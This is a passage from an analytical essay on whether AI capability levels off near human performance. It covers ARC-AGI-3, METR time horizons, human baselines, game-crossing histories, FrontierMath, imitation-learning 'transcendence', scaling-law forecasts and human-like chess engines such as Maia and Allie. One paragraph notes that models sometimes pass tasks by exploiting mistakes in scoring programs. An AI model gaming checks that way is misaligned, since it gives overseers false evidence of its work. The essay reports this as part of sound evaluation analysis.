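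Before the release, ARC Prize expected that models would need many more actions than people even once they could complete the games. But once a leading model worked out the rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. This is evidence against the idea that AI can succeed at new tasks only through huge amounts of trial and error. However, these are small games with fixed rules and definite endings, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a model would learn a job in an unfamiliar office.

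### How long a task a system can finish

Another way to compare AI with people is to measure the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish in five minutes a task that takes a person two hours.

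The estimate comes from a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. A simple version is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+t/H}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $H$ is the horizon. With a horizon of two hours, the model would succeed at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Real curves can be steeper or flatter than this one.

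The method becomes unreliable when a model can do most of the longest tasks in the collection. Suppose the longest tasks take people eight hours and a model attempts 20 of them. On the simple curve, 16 successes would imply a horizon of 32 hours, 18 would imply 72 hours and 19 would imply 152 hours. Three more successes make the estimate nearly five times as long, even though none of the tasks takes people more than eight hours.

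Testers also have to decide what counts as a success, because a model may pass by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program instead of doing the job. If three of the 19 successes in 20 attempts came about that way, counting them as failures would cut the horizon from 152 hours to 32. Discarding them would leave 16 successes in 17 attempts and a horizon of 128 hours.

No particular horizon corresponds to human level. Testers measure a task's length by how long it takes people, but people also fail some tasks, and their success rate also tends to fall as tasks get longer. If testers use only the times of people who finished, the comparison leaves out those who gave up or got the wrong answer. To match a model to people properly, testers would have to give the same tasks to a second group of people and fit the same curve to their results. Even then, a model with the same horizon as the people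 might work much faster.

### The quality of human baselines

Many test results come with no human comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has tables of results with columns for rival models but none for people. A score of 97.6 per cent on a collection of very hard mathematics problems suggests that Astra is good at mathematics, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether a professional mathematician would get 90 per cent or 5 per cent.

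When a human score exists, its meaning depends on how the testers obtained it. ARC-AGI-3's human baseline, drawn from 486 participants and 2,893 attempts, is better documented than those of many tests, but it still involves several debatable choices.

Participants earned their bonus for solving games and got nothing extra for using fewer actions, so the baseline may understate how efficiently people can play when they have a reason to. The models had no explicit instruction to save actions either, since the standard prompt told them only that they were playing a game and should try to win. It might be fairer to tell both groups that every action counts.

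The participants came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. The foundation did not select them for any special ability, but people who live near one city and volunteer for paid puzzles are not a random sample of adults. The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort. This is sensible for measuring what people can do, but it would be misleading for predicting how an ordinary worker would perform when bored.

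People and models also played under different conditions. People had a soft limit of 20 minutes a game and a hard limit of 30, while a model had to stop after five times the baseline number of actions on a level. People had no scratch pad, but the foundation's standard software lets a model carry its own notes from one turn to the next. A person can remember the last few moves without notes, so the notes may only make up for the model's lack of that memory. But they could give the model an advantage in longer games, where a person starts to forget details.

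Prior experience is harder to equalise. A human tester has not seen the games before, but a model may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the puzzles, although the prompt had not explained which colours the numbers stood for. The foundation took this as strong evidence that material from the ARC tests had been in the training data. Such a model may score higher than a person without learning any faster, because the task is less new to it.

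The choice of statistic can also decide the result. Suppose four people finish a level in 20, 30, 50 and 90 actions. ARC-AGI-3's rule uses the third-lowest count, so the baseline is 50, and a model that needs 45 actions beats it. The conventional median is halfway between 30 and 50, which makes the baseline 40, and the same model falls short with a score of 79 per cent. When only a handful of people finish, one unusually good or bad player can change the baseline considerably.

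Small samples are a particular problem for anyone trying to show that a system does not exceed people. Suppose ten people take a test and average 100, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. The true population average could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 111, so a system that scores 108 is statistically indistinguishable from the average person, but it may be well above that level. Finding no clear difference is weak evidence of a match when the test could not have detected a moderate difference. With 1,000 people, the uncertainty shrinks to about one point either way, and the same system would clearly be above the human average.

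## Whether AI progress slows near human performance

If AI is going to level off near human level, its progress should slow as it approaches the performance of the best people and stay slower afterwards. Machines have already passed people in several games and on a few tests, so there are records of how fast they improved before and after.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

Chess has the longest record. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, estimates that machines took 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human rating. It puts the bottom of the human range at a rating of 800, typical for a beginner, and the top at 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The first program that could play a complete game appeared in 1957, and a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec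 puts a machine at about 800 in that year. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2,902, higher than any person had scored by 2020.

AI Impacts did not count Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov as the end of the crossing, because winning one match doesn't show that a computer is the stronger player overall. Counting it would have shortened the crossing to 40 years.

The group's studies of other tasks give these results, with progress above the human range counted up to 2020:

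| Task | Enters human range | Leaves it | Years in range | Years of progress above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | At least 14 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 | At least 3 |
| Draughts | 1956 to 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 | 13, then perfect play |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 | At least 2 |
| ImageNet (recognising pictures) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | At least 5 |

If AI takes a long time to cross the range of human ability, that shows the range is wide, which counts against Bostrom's picture of a train that rushes through Humanville. It doesn't show that progress slowed near the top of the range. Chess programs gained 2,102 rating points in the 49 years to 2006, or about 43 a year. By July 2020 the best program had gained another 656 points and stood at 3,558, a rate of about 47 a year. People and programs mostly play in separate rating pools, so the small difference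 between the two rates means little, but there is no sign of a slowdown at the level of the best human players. Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about 0.02 points a game against the 2020 program.

Progress in English draughts stopped 13 years after machines passed the best human players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* ends its record in 2007, when a program achieved perfect play, though a program could still get better at exploiting weaker opponents' mistakes. The game itself sets this limit, which is well above human level.

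#### How far to trust the dates

Some of the early dates are little more than guesses. Moravec gives no source for his 1957 figure, and another chart has a machine above 1,000 around 1950. Early Go programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relied on informed guesses that the programs had overtaken beginners by 1987.

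The measured crossing of the human range in StarCraft, a real-time video game of war and resource management, ends with a win over a strong professional rather than the best player in the world. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a player known as MaNa 5–0 in December 2018. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, notes that MaNa had apparently come 13th in that year's championship circuit. Critics complained that AlphaStar won because it could give commands faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought they were mostly right. If the task is StarCraft at human speed, the crossing may have ended later than 2018.

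ImageNet, the exception in the table, is a large collection of labelled pictures, and a program gets five guesses at what each picture shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people took the test and got between 74 and 89 per cent right, with a median of 81. The top of the paper's human range came from the better of two trained annotators, who got 5.1 per cent of the pictures wrong. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent study, treats the same 5.1 per cent as *average* human performance, and dates superhuman performance to 2017, when a program made about half as many errors. Hardly anyone practises sorting pictures into a thousand categories, so it's hard to say which study is right.

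How much progress on ImageNet slowed after 2015 depends on how one measures it. The error rate of the best program fell from 15.3 per cent in 2012 to 4.5 per cent in 2015, and then to roughly 2.5 per cent in 2017. Accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points a year until 2015, when machines passed the trained annotator, and by about 1 point a year afterwards, which looks like a sharp slowdown. But the error rate fell by about a third a year before 2015 and by about a quarter a year afterwards, which is a mild slowdown.

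How many years AI takes to master a task also depends on the resources people put into it, as well as on the task's difficulty. Genewein and colleagues say that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the 49 years of progress in chess, that growth multiplies to more than 400 million. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that they estimate for recent AI, the same increase would take less than nine years. The comparison is rough, because chess programmers also spent more and found better algorithms, so the true increase in effective compute was larger. Still, much of the half-century in chess was spent waiting for faster computers.

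There are also very few cases. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index last updated in 2022, lists studies of five tasks, and ImageNet is a sixth. Four of the six are games. A study can date the end of a crossing only if machines have finished it, so the sample leaves out every task on which machines were stuck below the best people. It also tends to leave out tasks like arithmetic, where machines overtook people almost at once. In limit poker, where the rules fix the size of each bet, the independent study counts 18 years from a "better than average" program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. But it notes that researchers tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs. It is therefore unclear when programs overtook the average player.

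The range studies give only moderate support to the forecast that AI will pass human level. Progress did not halt at the top of the human range in any of the tasks studied, but those tasks are narrow and have clear scores. The studies also give some reason to expect AI to spend years within the human range on work where people's abilities vary a great deal.

### The same crossing in a single training run

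Measuring progress within a single training run removes much of the effect of investment, because the hardware and method stay the same while the system improves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the best-known example, AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games.

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Its neural network rated possible moves and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search used the network to explore 1,600 continuations, and it usually found a better move than the network alone. The training algorithm then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the actual winner more accurately. The improved network made the next search stronger, which produced better games for the network to learn from.

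The last two entries below come from a second run with a larger network. The 21-day figure is from Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*.

| Training time | Level reached |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | Grabs stones greedily, like a human beginner |
| 19 hours | Shows the fundamentals of Go strategy |
| Within 24 hours | Beats a similar player trained on human games |
| 36 hours | Passes AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 |
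| 72 hours | Beats AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 |
| 21 days | Passes AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals 60–0 |
| 40 days | Beats AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11 |

If AlphaGo Lee stands for the best human players, AlphaGo Zero crossed the human range in about 33 hours, while the field as a whole took more than 30 years. That speed doesn't mean AlphaGo Zero learned efficiently, because it played 4.9 million games in the first three days, or about 2.4 million in 36 hours if the pace was steady. A person playing ten games a day would need about 670 years to play 2.4 million.

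The learning curve did eventually flatten, but far above the human range. In a final tournament, AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. The second run therefore took three weeks to reach roughly AlphaGo Master's level and nearly three more to gain about another 330 points. AlphaGo Master was already so far ahead of AlphaGo Lee that the older program would be expected to win fewer than two games in a thousand against it. Silver and colleagues describe learning as smooth up to the slowdown.

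AlphaGo Zero didn't learn Go in the order people do. It learned ladders, a simple capturing sequence that beginners learn early, surprisingly late. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that professionals use and later chose previously unknown variations over them. A system can evidently surpass the best human players while its understanding of the game still has gaps a beginner would notice.

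This is strong evidence that human level has no special significance in Go. It is much weaker evidence about AI in general, because the rules of Go determine who won and a computer can play millions of games quickly. Someone who expects AI to level off because of the limits of human data would have predicted the same result, since AlphaGo Zero used no human data.

### Why a full score can look like a plateau

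AI has recently progressed very fast in mathematics. Tier 4 is the most difficult part of FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

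The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch fixed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems in between, but the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been so faulty that no correct answer could earn a mark, the best system of 2025 would have solved only roughly 9 per cent of the sound problems (about 5 of the remaining 58 percentage points).

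A graph of these scores will rise steeply and then go flat even if mathematical ability keeps growing, because no points are left to gain. A perfect score also does not prove that a system can solve every problem of this difficulty, since a system that fails one in fifteen would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 43 right.

Errors in a test's answers can further lower the highest useful score. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that around 6 per cent of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so a program that recognises every picture correctly may still lose marks, although having five guesses per picture makes this less likely. The trained annotator already scored almost 95 per cent, which left little room for a program to score above human level.

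Game ratings have no such limit, but in subjects without opponents, testers need problems that people have not solved, or measures with no upper limit, such as the money a fundraiser brings in. The rise in FrontierMath scores is good evidence against a slowdown on hard problems with known answers, but it can't show how far AI has surpassed mathematicians or whether progress will slow on problems whose answers nobody knows.

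### Whether human data set a ceiling

One explanation for why AI progress might level off near human performance is that a model trained to imitate people can't become better than they are. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in chess. The researchers started with about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500. Each model learned to predict the next character using only the written record of the moves and the result, without being given the rules, shown a board or rewarded for winning.

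Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as a model performing better than every player whose games it learned from. This seems impossible, because a model that has learned perfectly chooses each move as often as its players did. Its average result is therefore the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best player's.

The argument fails if the model stops choosing moves in those proportions. A setting called the temperature, written τ, controls how strongly it prefers the likeliest move:

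$$p_i(\tau)=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's original probability for move $i$. Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players find the best move, 35 per cent make one mistake and 25 per cent make another. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. This rises to 46 per cent at 0.5 and about 79 per cent at 0.1, and when the temperature is close to zero the model almost always plays the best move. At low temperatures, the model works like a majority vote among the players it learned from, which removes mistakes that only some of them make.

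At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 reached ratings of about 1,500. The first model may have been nearer 1,450, but even then it would average about 0.93 points a game against the best player in its training data. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, probably because weak players play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

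The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues think the players it learned from were too much alike. A player rated 1,000 may be something like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, which a vote can remove. But random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000, because players rated 1,500 all lack some of the same knowledge. In positions that came up often enough to compare, the moves became less varied as the rating limit rose. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the model might also have stopped at around 1,500 because a small model can only play so well from written moves alone.

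*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, separated three ways an imitator can outperform its teachers. The team invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained a small language model, GPT-2, on paragraphs the experts wrote.

The simplest way is the majority vote. When each of 100 experts knew only a fifth of the facts, the model still answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the right answer is the most common.

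A model can also benefit when people write mostly about what they know. If lawyers write most of the text about law and cryptographers write most of the text about codes, the model learns each subject from experts and ends up with a wider range of expertise than either group. This works even if most people share the same misconceptions about law, as long as they don't write about it much.

Finally, a model can combine facts from different experts to answer questions that none of them could answer alone. One expert might know where a composer was born, and another might know who founded that town. A model that learns both facts can identify the founder of the composer's birthplace. To do this, it must learn to connect facts in general, instead of memorising each answer separately.

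These results show that training on human data doesn't limit a model to the level of the best individual. They also suggest a possible limit, because in all three cases the model uses knowledge that people already had. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model's ability to remove errors isn't evidence that it can find solutions a human expert could never devise. I would expect a system that only imitates to improve a lot on weak or narrow teachers but only a little on the best specialists, whose remaining mistakes tend to be ones that everyone makes. That moderately favours the view that such a system would level off near the combined knowledge of human experts, which is already more than any one person knows.

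Most current systems don't only imitate, however. AlphaGo Master started with human games but also learned by playing, and it beat leading professionals 60–0, so the human data didn't hold it at human level. It lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero, and Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the winning program's strength to its freedom from the limits of human knowledge. The loss suggests that the human games may have done some lasting harm, although AlphaGo Zero's 40 days of training make the comparison hard to interpret.

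### New ideas or faster use of old ones

Lerchner's hypothesis of an abstraction barrier holds that AI can't get beyond the concepts in its data. Solving problems that people have failed to solve wouldn't necessarily disprove it, because AI could do so without forming new concepts, by searching faster or knowing more of the literature. Mathematical results from 2026 are the best evidence so far, but they are difficult to interpret.

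In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had once tried to disprove it, said he was impressed. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported resolving long-standing problems or making substantial progress on them. Experts who read the papers closely told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it, although OpenAI had first said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

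Those two results look like the third kind of transcendence, in which a model combines knowledge from different people. Much good human mathematics also consists of combining knowledge in this way, but doing so doesn't require any concept that was missing from the training data.

The claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem in September raised a similar question. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find it and another 17 to write and check a formal version, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing power. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. Until someone establishes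 where the main ideas came from, the proof is better evidence of the model's ability to finish an argument than of its originality.

#### The October manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of mathematical results, largely the work of an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. About 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement as written, but people still have to check that the statement means what the paper claims and judge whether the result matters.

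OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the 722, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because few mathematicians could have read many of the papers so soon. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the majority that had no Lean proof.

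Readers disagreed sharply about the quality of the texts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage, while Michael Douglas of Harvard thought a new era had begun for mathematics. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. An unreadable proof may contain a new idea that the model explained badly, or it may contain no interesting idea, and mathematicians will find out which only if someone manages to rewrite it.

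Some of the questions themselves may be more revealing, because the model may have posed them. Several mathematicians suggested this because the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the model did choose good questions, it did a part of research that people who set tests normally do for it. Even then, posing a good question doesn't always require new concepts.

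Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Those failures would help show whether AI progress is slowing, because researchers can't calculate a success rate from the solved problems alone. With both lists, they could ask mathematicians to rate the difficulty of each problem and see how quickly the model's success rate falls as problems get harder. Repeating this with the next model would show whether success rates were improving as quickly on hard problems as on easy ones.

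The mathematical results strongly support the forecast that AI will pass human level at solving well-defined problems, particularly where a computer has checked the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis reported in November adds support, although a mathematician worked on it with Claude. These results are at most weak evidence against the abstraction barrier.

#### Persuasion

Mathematics is unusually easy to check, so progress there might continue while other abilities level off. Persuasion is a useful comparison because no program can check a persuasive argument line by line. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. The AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate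 real money.

The donation result is particularly informative because the amount raised has no maximum that human experts are already close to. An AI that only matched the canvassers would have raised about as much as they did. The result counts against the idea that AI must level off wherever people judge the results. I give it moderate weight because it comes from one preprint about one kind of social skill.

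The result may be weaker evidence about work that is hard to judge. People can donate without understanding why an appeal is persuasive, and donations provide a quick, clear score. The AI's win over the canvassers also doesn't show that it understands people in a new way, because it could have won by knowing more facts or applying familiar techniques more consistently.

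## Whether training can be aimed at a chosen level of ability

AlphaGo Master learned from human games and still became far stronger than human players, so a developer who wants a system at human level can't rely on human data to keep it there. The developer would have to aim for that level, either by stopping an ordinary training run early or by training for something other than the best possible result.

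### Forecasting what a training run will produce

Developers track pre-training by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A loss of 2.00 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 per cent, and a loss of 1.97 to about 13.9 per cent.

The loss falls smoothly as training grows. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual form of the relationship as

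$$L(C)=\alpha C^{-\beta}$$

where C is the amount of computation and L is the part of the loss that further training can remove. Developers estimate α and β from small, cheap models and extend the curve to a large one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a well-known success. The company accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems, but said that some abilities remained hard to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, started from the same contrast between a predictable loss and unpredictable abilities.

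One reason for the contrast is that a test score can jump while the loss barely moves. Suppose that a model's accuracy on some test depends on its loss like this:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-40(2.00-\text{loss})}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants a model to match people who score 50 per cent on a test, and plans a training run that should end at a loss of 2.00. If the loss comes out at 1.97, the forecast was wrong by only 1.5 per cent, but the model scores 77 per cent. To keep the score between 45 and 55 per cent, the developer would have to forecast the loss to within 0.005. In many real cases, the score changes less sharply with loss.

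The average loss also doesn't show which subjects the model is getting better at. If 1 per cent of the text is about chemistry and the loss on that part falls from 3.0 to 2.0, the overall loss falls by only 0.01. On multiple-choice tests, the score also depends on how the model spreads probability among the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40 per cent will choose it if three wrong answers have 20 per cent each, but not if one of them has 45 per cent.

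More recent attempts to forecast test scores have had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models with the same loss can perform differently on the same task, and that the choice of training data affects scores even when the amount of computation is the same. A curve fitted to earlier models may therefore be poor at predicting the scores of a model trained on a different mix of text.

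Other results are more encouraging. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) forecasts scores from the amount of training computation and the length of the material in the prompt. Its forecasts worked well for models left out of the fitting, across a thousandfold range of computation. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), other researchers have shown that a curve with only two adjustable numbers can fit accuracy directly, provided the model already does better than guessing, as a model near a human-level target usually would. But a forecast good enough to justify the cost of a training run can still be too rough to hit a narrow target.

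Even a perfect forecast of pre-training would not be enough to predict a model's final level of ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later stages of training can change task performance substantially without any change in pre-training compute.

### Stopping at a tested level

Instead of relying on a forecast, a developer can save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training, test every copy, and keep the one closest to the human baseline. If accuracy jumps from 40 to 60 per cent between two copies, they can go back to the earlier one and save copies more often from there. This would probably work for a single ability with a good test.

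It fails when the developer wants to match people at several abilities, because these improve at different points in the same training run. Suppose three abilities follow curves of the same shape as the one above but reach 50 per cent at losses of 2.10, 2.00 and 1.90, and people score 50 per cent on all three.

| Loss | Ability A | Ability B | Ability C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 50% | 2% | 0.03% |
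| 2.00 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 1.90 | 99.97% | 98% | 50% |

No copy from this run matches people at all three abilities, however often the developer saves one. The developer could try to bring the curves together by using less text that teaches A and more that teaches C. That might be feasible with three abilities, but with thousands, every adjustment to one would affect many others, and some would have no test.

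Stopping the chess program Leela's training early made it weaker, but did not make it play like people of any particular strength. Leela starts with random moves and learns by playing against itself, and its developers have kept versions from many points in its training. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested eight of these versions to see how often each chose the move a person had made in the same position. One of the stronger versions matched people's moves about 40 per cent of the time, whether the people were rated 1,100, 1,500 or 1,900.

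### Chess programs that imitate a chosen rating

The same researchers built Maia, a program trained directly to imitate players at a chosen level. They adapted Leela's neural network and trained it on human games from Lichess instead of on games against itself. They made nine versions, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1,100 to 1,999, and trained each on 12 million games between players in its band. Maia plays the move that its network predicts is most likely for a person at that level, without looking ahead at later moves.

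Each version was best at predicting the moves of players in or near its own rating band. Maia 1100 peaked at 50.8 per cent of moves predicted correctly, and Maia 1900 at 52.9 per cent. All nine predicted moves better across these ratings than any version of Leela or Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.

Maia's success depended on weaker players making predictable mistakes, not just more random ones. When a person made a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be captured, Maia predicted the exact move more than a quarter of the time. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, concluded that there is such a thing as "1100-rated style". In chess, at least, many players at the same level of ability share particular mistakes, and a program can learn them.

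Later versions predict people's moves more accurately. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input, and raised average accuracy to 53.25 per cent, from 51.39 for the best of the original versions. It was also more consistent across ratings. In about 27 per cent of positions, the probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with about 1 per cent for the original Maia. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which reached 57.1 per cent on a different set of games.

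A program that predicts 57 per cent of a 1,500-rated player's moves could still be stronger or weaker than that player, depending on what it plays in the other 43 per cent of cases. Even Maia 1100 and Maia 1900, trained on games between players rated 800 points apart, choose the same move 65 per cent of the time.

#### Why Maia plays above its level

The original Maia models are stronger than the people they imitate. On Lichess, the version trained on players rated 1,100 to 1,199 was rated 1,510 in rapid games, which last roughly 10 to 25 minutes a side, and 1,446 in blitz, which is faster. At 1,510, it could expect about 0.89 points a game against a player rated 1,150. The version trained on players rated 1,500 to 1,599 was much closer to their level, with a Lichess rating of 1,662 in rapid games.

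Maia overshoots because it always plays the most likely move, which works like a majority vote. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1,100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Choosing the likeliest move also worked like a vote in the *Transcendence* experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but their model trained on players rated up to 1,500 gained nothing from it. That result fits the smaller overshoot of the 1,500 version of Maia.

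The obvious remedy is to have the program choose each move as often as people do, including mistakes. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tried this with a program called Allie in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*.

#### Allie

Allie treats a chess game like a text in which the moves are the words. It learned from 91 million blitz games, each beginning with a code for the two players' ratings. It predicts the next move, how long a person would think before making it, and who will win. To play at a chosen strength, Allie receives the matching rating at the start of the game and continues as it predicts a player with that rating would.

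The researchers put four versions of Allie on Lichess, along with a version of Maia that used whichever of its nine networks was closest to the opponent's rating. Over several weeks, 2,412 people played 7,483 games against the five programs. Four of the programs were set to match their opponents' strength, while one version of Allie was always set to play at a rating of 2,500. The researchers used the results to estimate each program's strength against opponents in each 200-point rating range. The "gap" below is the difference between that strength and the opponents' average rating.

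| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Strength against 1,100-rated players | Strength against 2,500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest version | 146 | 336 | 1,251 | 2,138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1,134 | 2,136 |
| Allie, equal search on every move | 80 | 166 | 1,180 | 2,318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1,196 | 2,528 |

Against weak players, Maia overshot by 151 points and Allie without search by only 34. This version of Allie chose moves in proportion to their probability, so the committee explanation predicts its smaller overshoot, though the programs also differ in other ways.

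Both programs fell more than 350 points short against experts. Maia had no network trained on players above 1,999, but Allie was trained on stronger players and did no better. Strong players work out what will happen several moves ahead, and a program that only predicts their next move can apparently reproduce just part of that calculation. The researchers therefore let Allie explore possible continuations before choosing a move. How much the adaptive version explores depends on how long it predicts a person would think about the position, with an average of 50 simulated continuations a move. This version came within 28 points of the experts.

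The same search made Allie match beginners less closely, raising the overshoot from 34 to 96 points. A developer could probably reduce the overshoot by giving Allie less search against weaker opponents, but would have to find the right amount by testing, because the method doesn't set it automatically.

An average gap of 49 rating points is small. The stronger player can expect to score about 57 out of 100 games. Part of the gap may also be chance. If the games were spread evenly, each program played only about 190 against each group of opponents, enough to estimate its rating to within roughly 50 points either way. Allie is good evidence that training, combined with a carefully set amount of search, can bring a system close to a chosen human level on one task.

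#### What a matching rating leaves out

Chess sites have long created weaker opponents by restricting a strong program, usually by limiting how many moves ahead it can look. These programs can win about as often as a person of a given rating, but they don't play like one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that restricted versions of Stockfish matched the human move only 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Even the weakest versions matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) compared people with restricted versions of Stockfish at the same estimated rating and found that the program kept more tension on the board, while people tended to simplify. That comparison is only suggestive because the estimated ratings were very uncertain for the most restricted versions.

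The rating setting on such a program can also mislead. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) checked Stockfish's built-in limiter to get opponents of known strength for testing chess programs written by AI. Raising the setting from 2,400 to 2,600 added only about 100 points of real strength. Stockfish also has a separate skill setting, but a faster computer makes the program stronger at any given skill level, so anyone who wants a particular strength has to measure it again on each machine.

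A restricted Stockfish still has its full ability, which a user can unlock by removing the restriction. The newer imitators, Maia-2, Maia-3 and Allie, have a similar weakness because each uses one network for all ratings, so the network that plays like a beginner can also play like an expert. Anyone can download CSSLab's *Maia-3* and change its target rating with a single setting. The original Maia 1100 comes closer to a real limit, because it learned only from games between 1,100-rated players and has no stronger setting.

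### Why chess is an easy case

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess because it has three things their method needs. Computers already play it better than people, so a program won't fail to match a player because it is too weak. Websites record enormous numbers of human moves, along with the exact position in which each was made. Players range from beginners to world champions and are all rated on one accurate scale.

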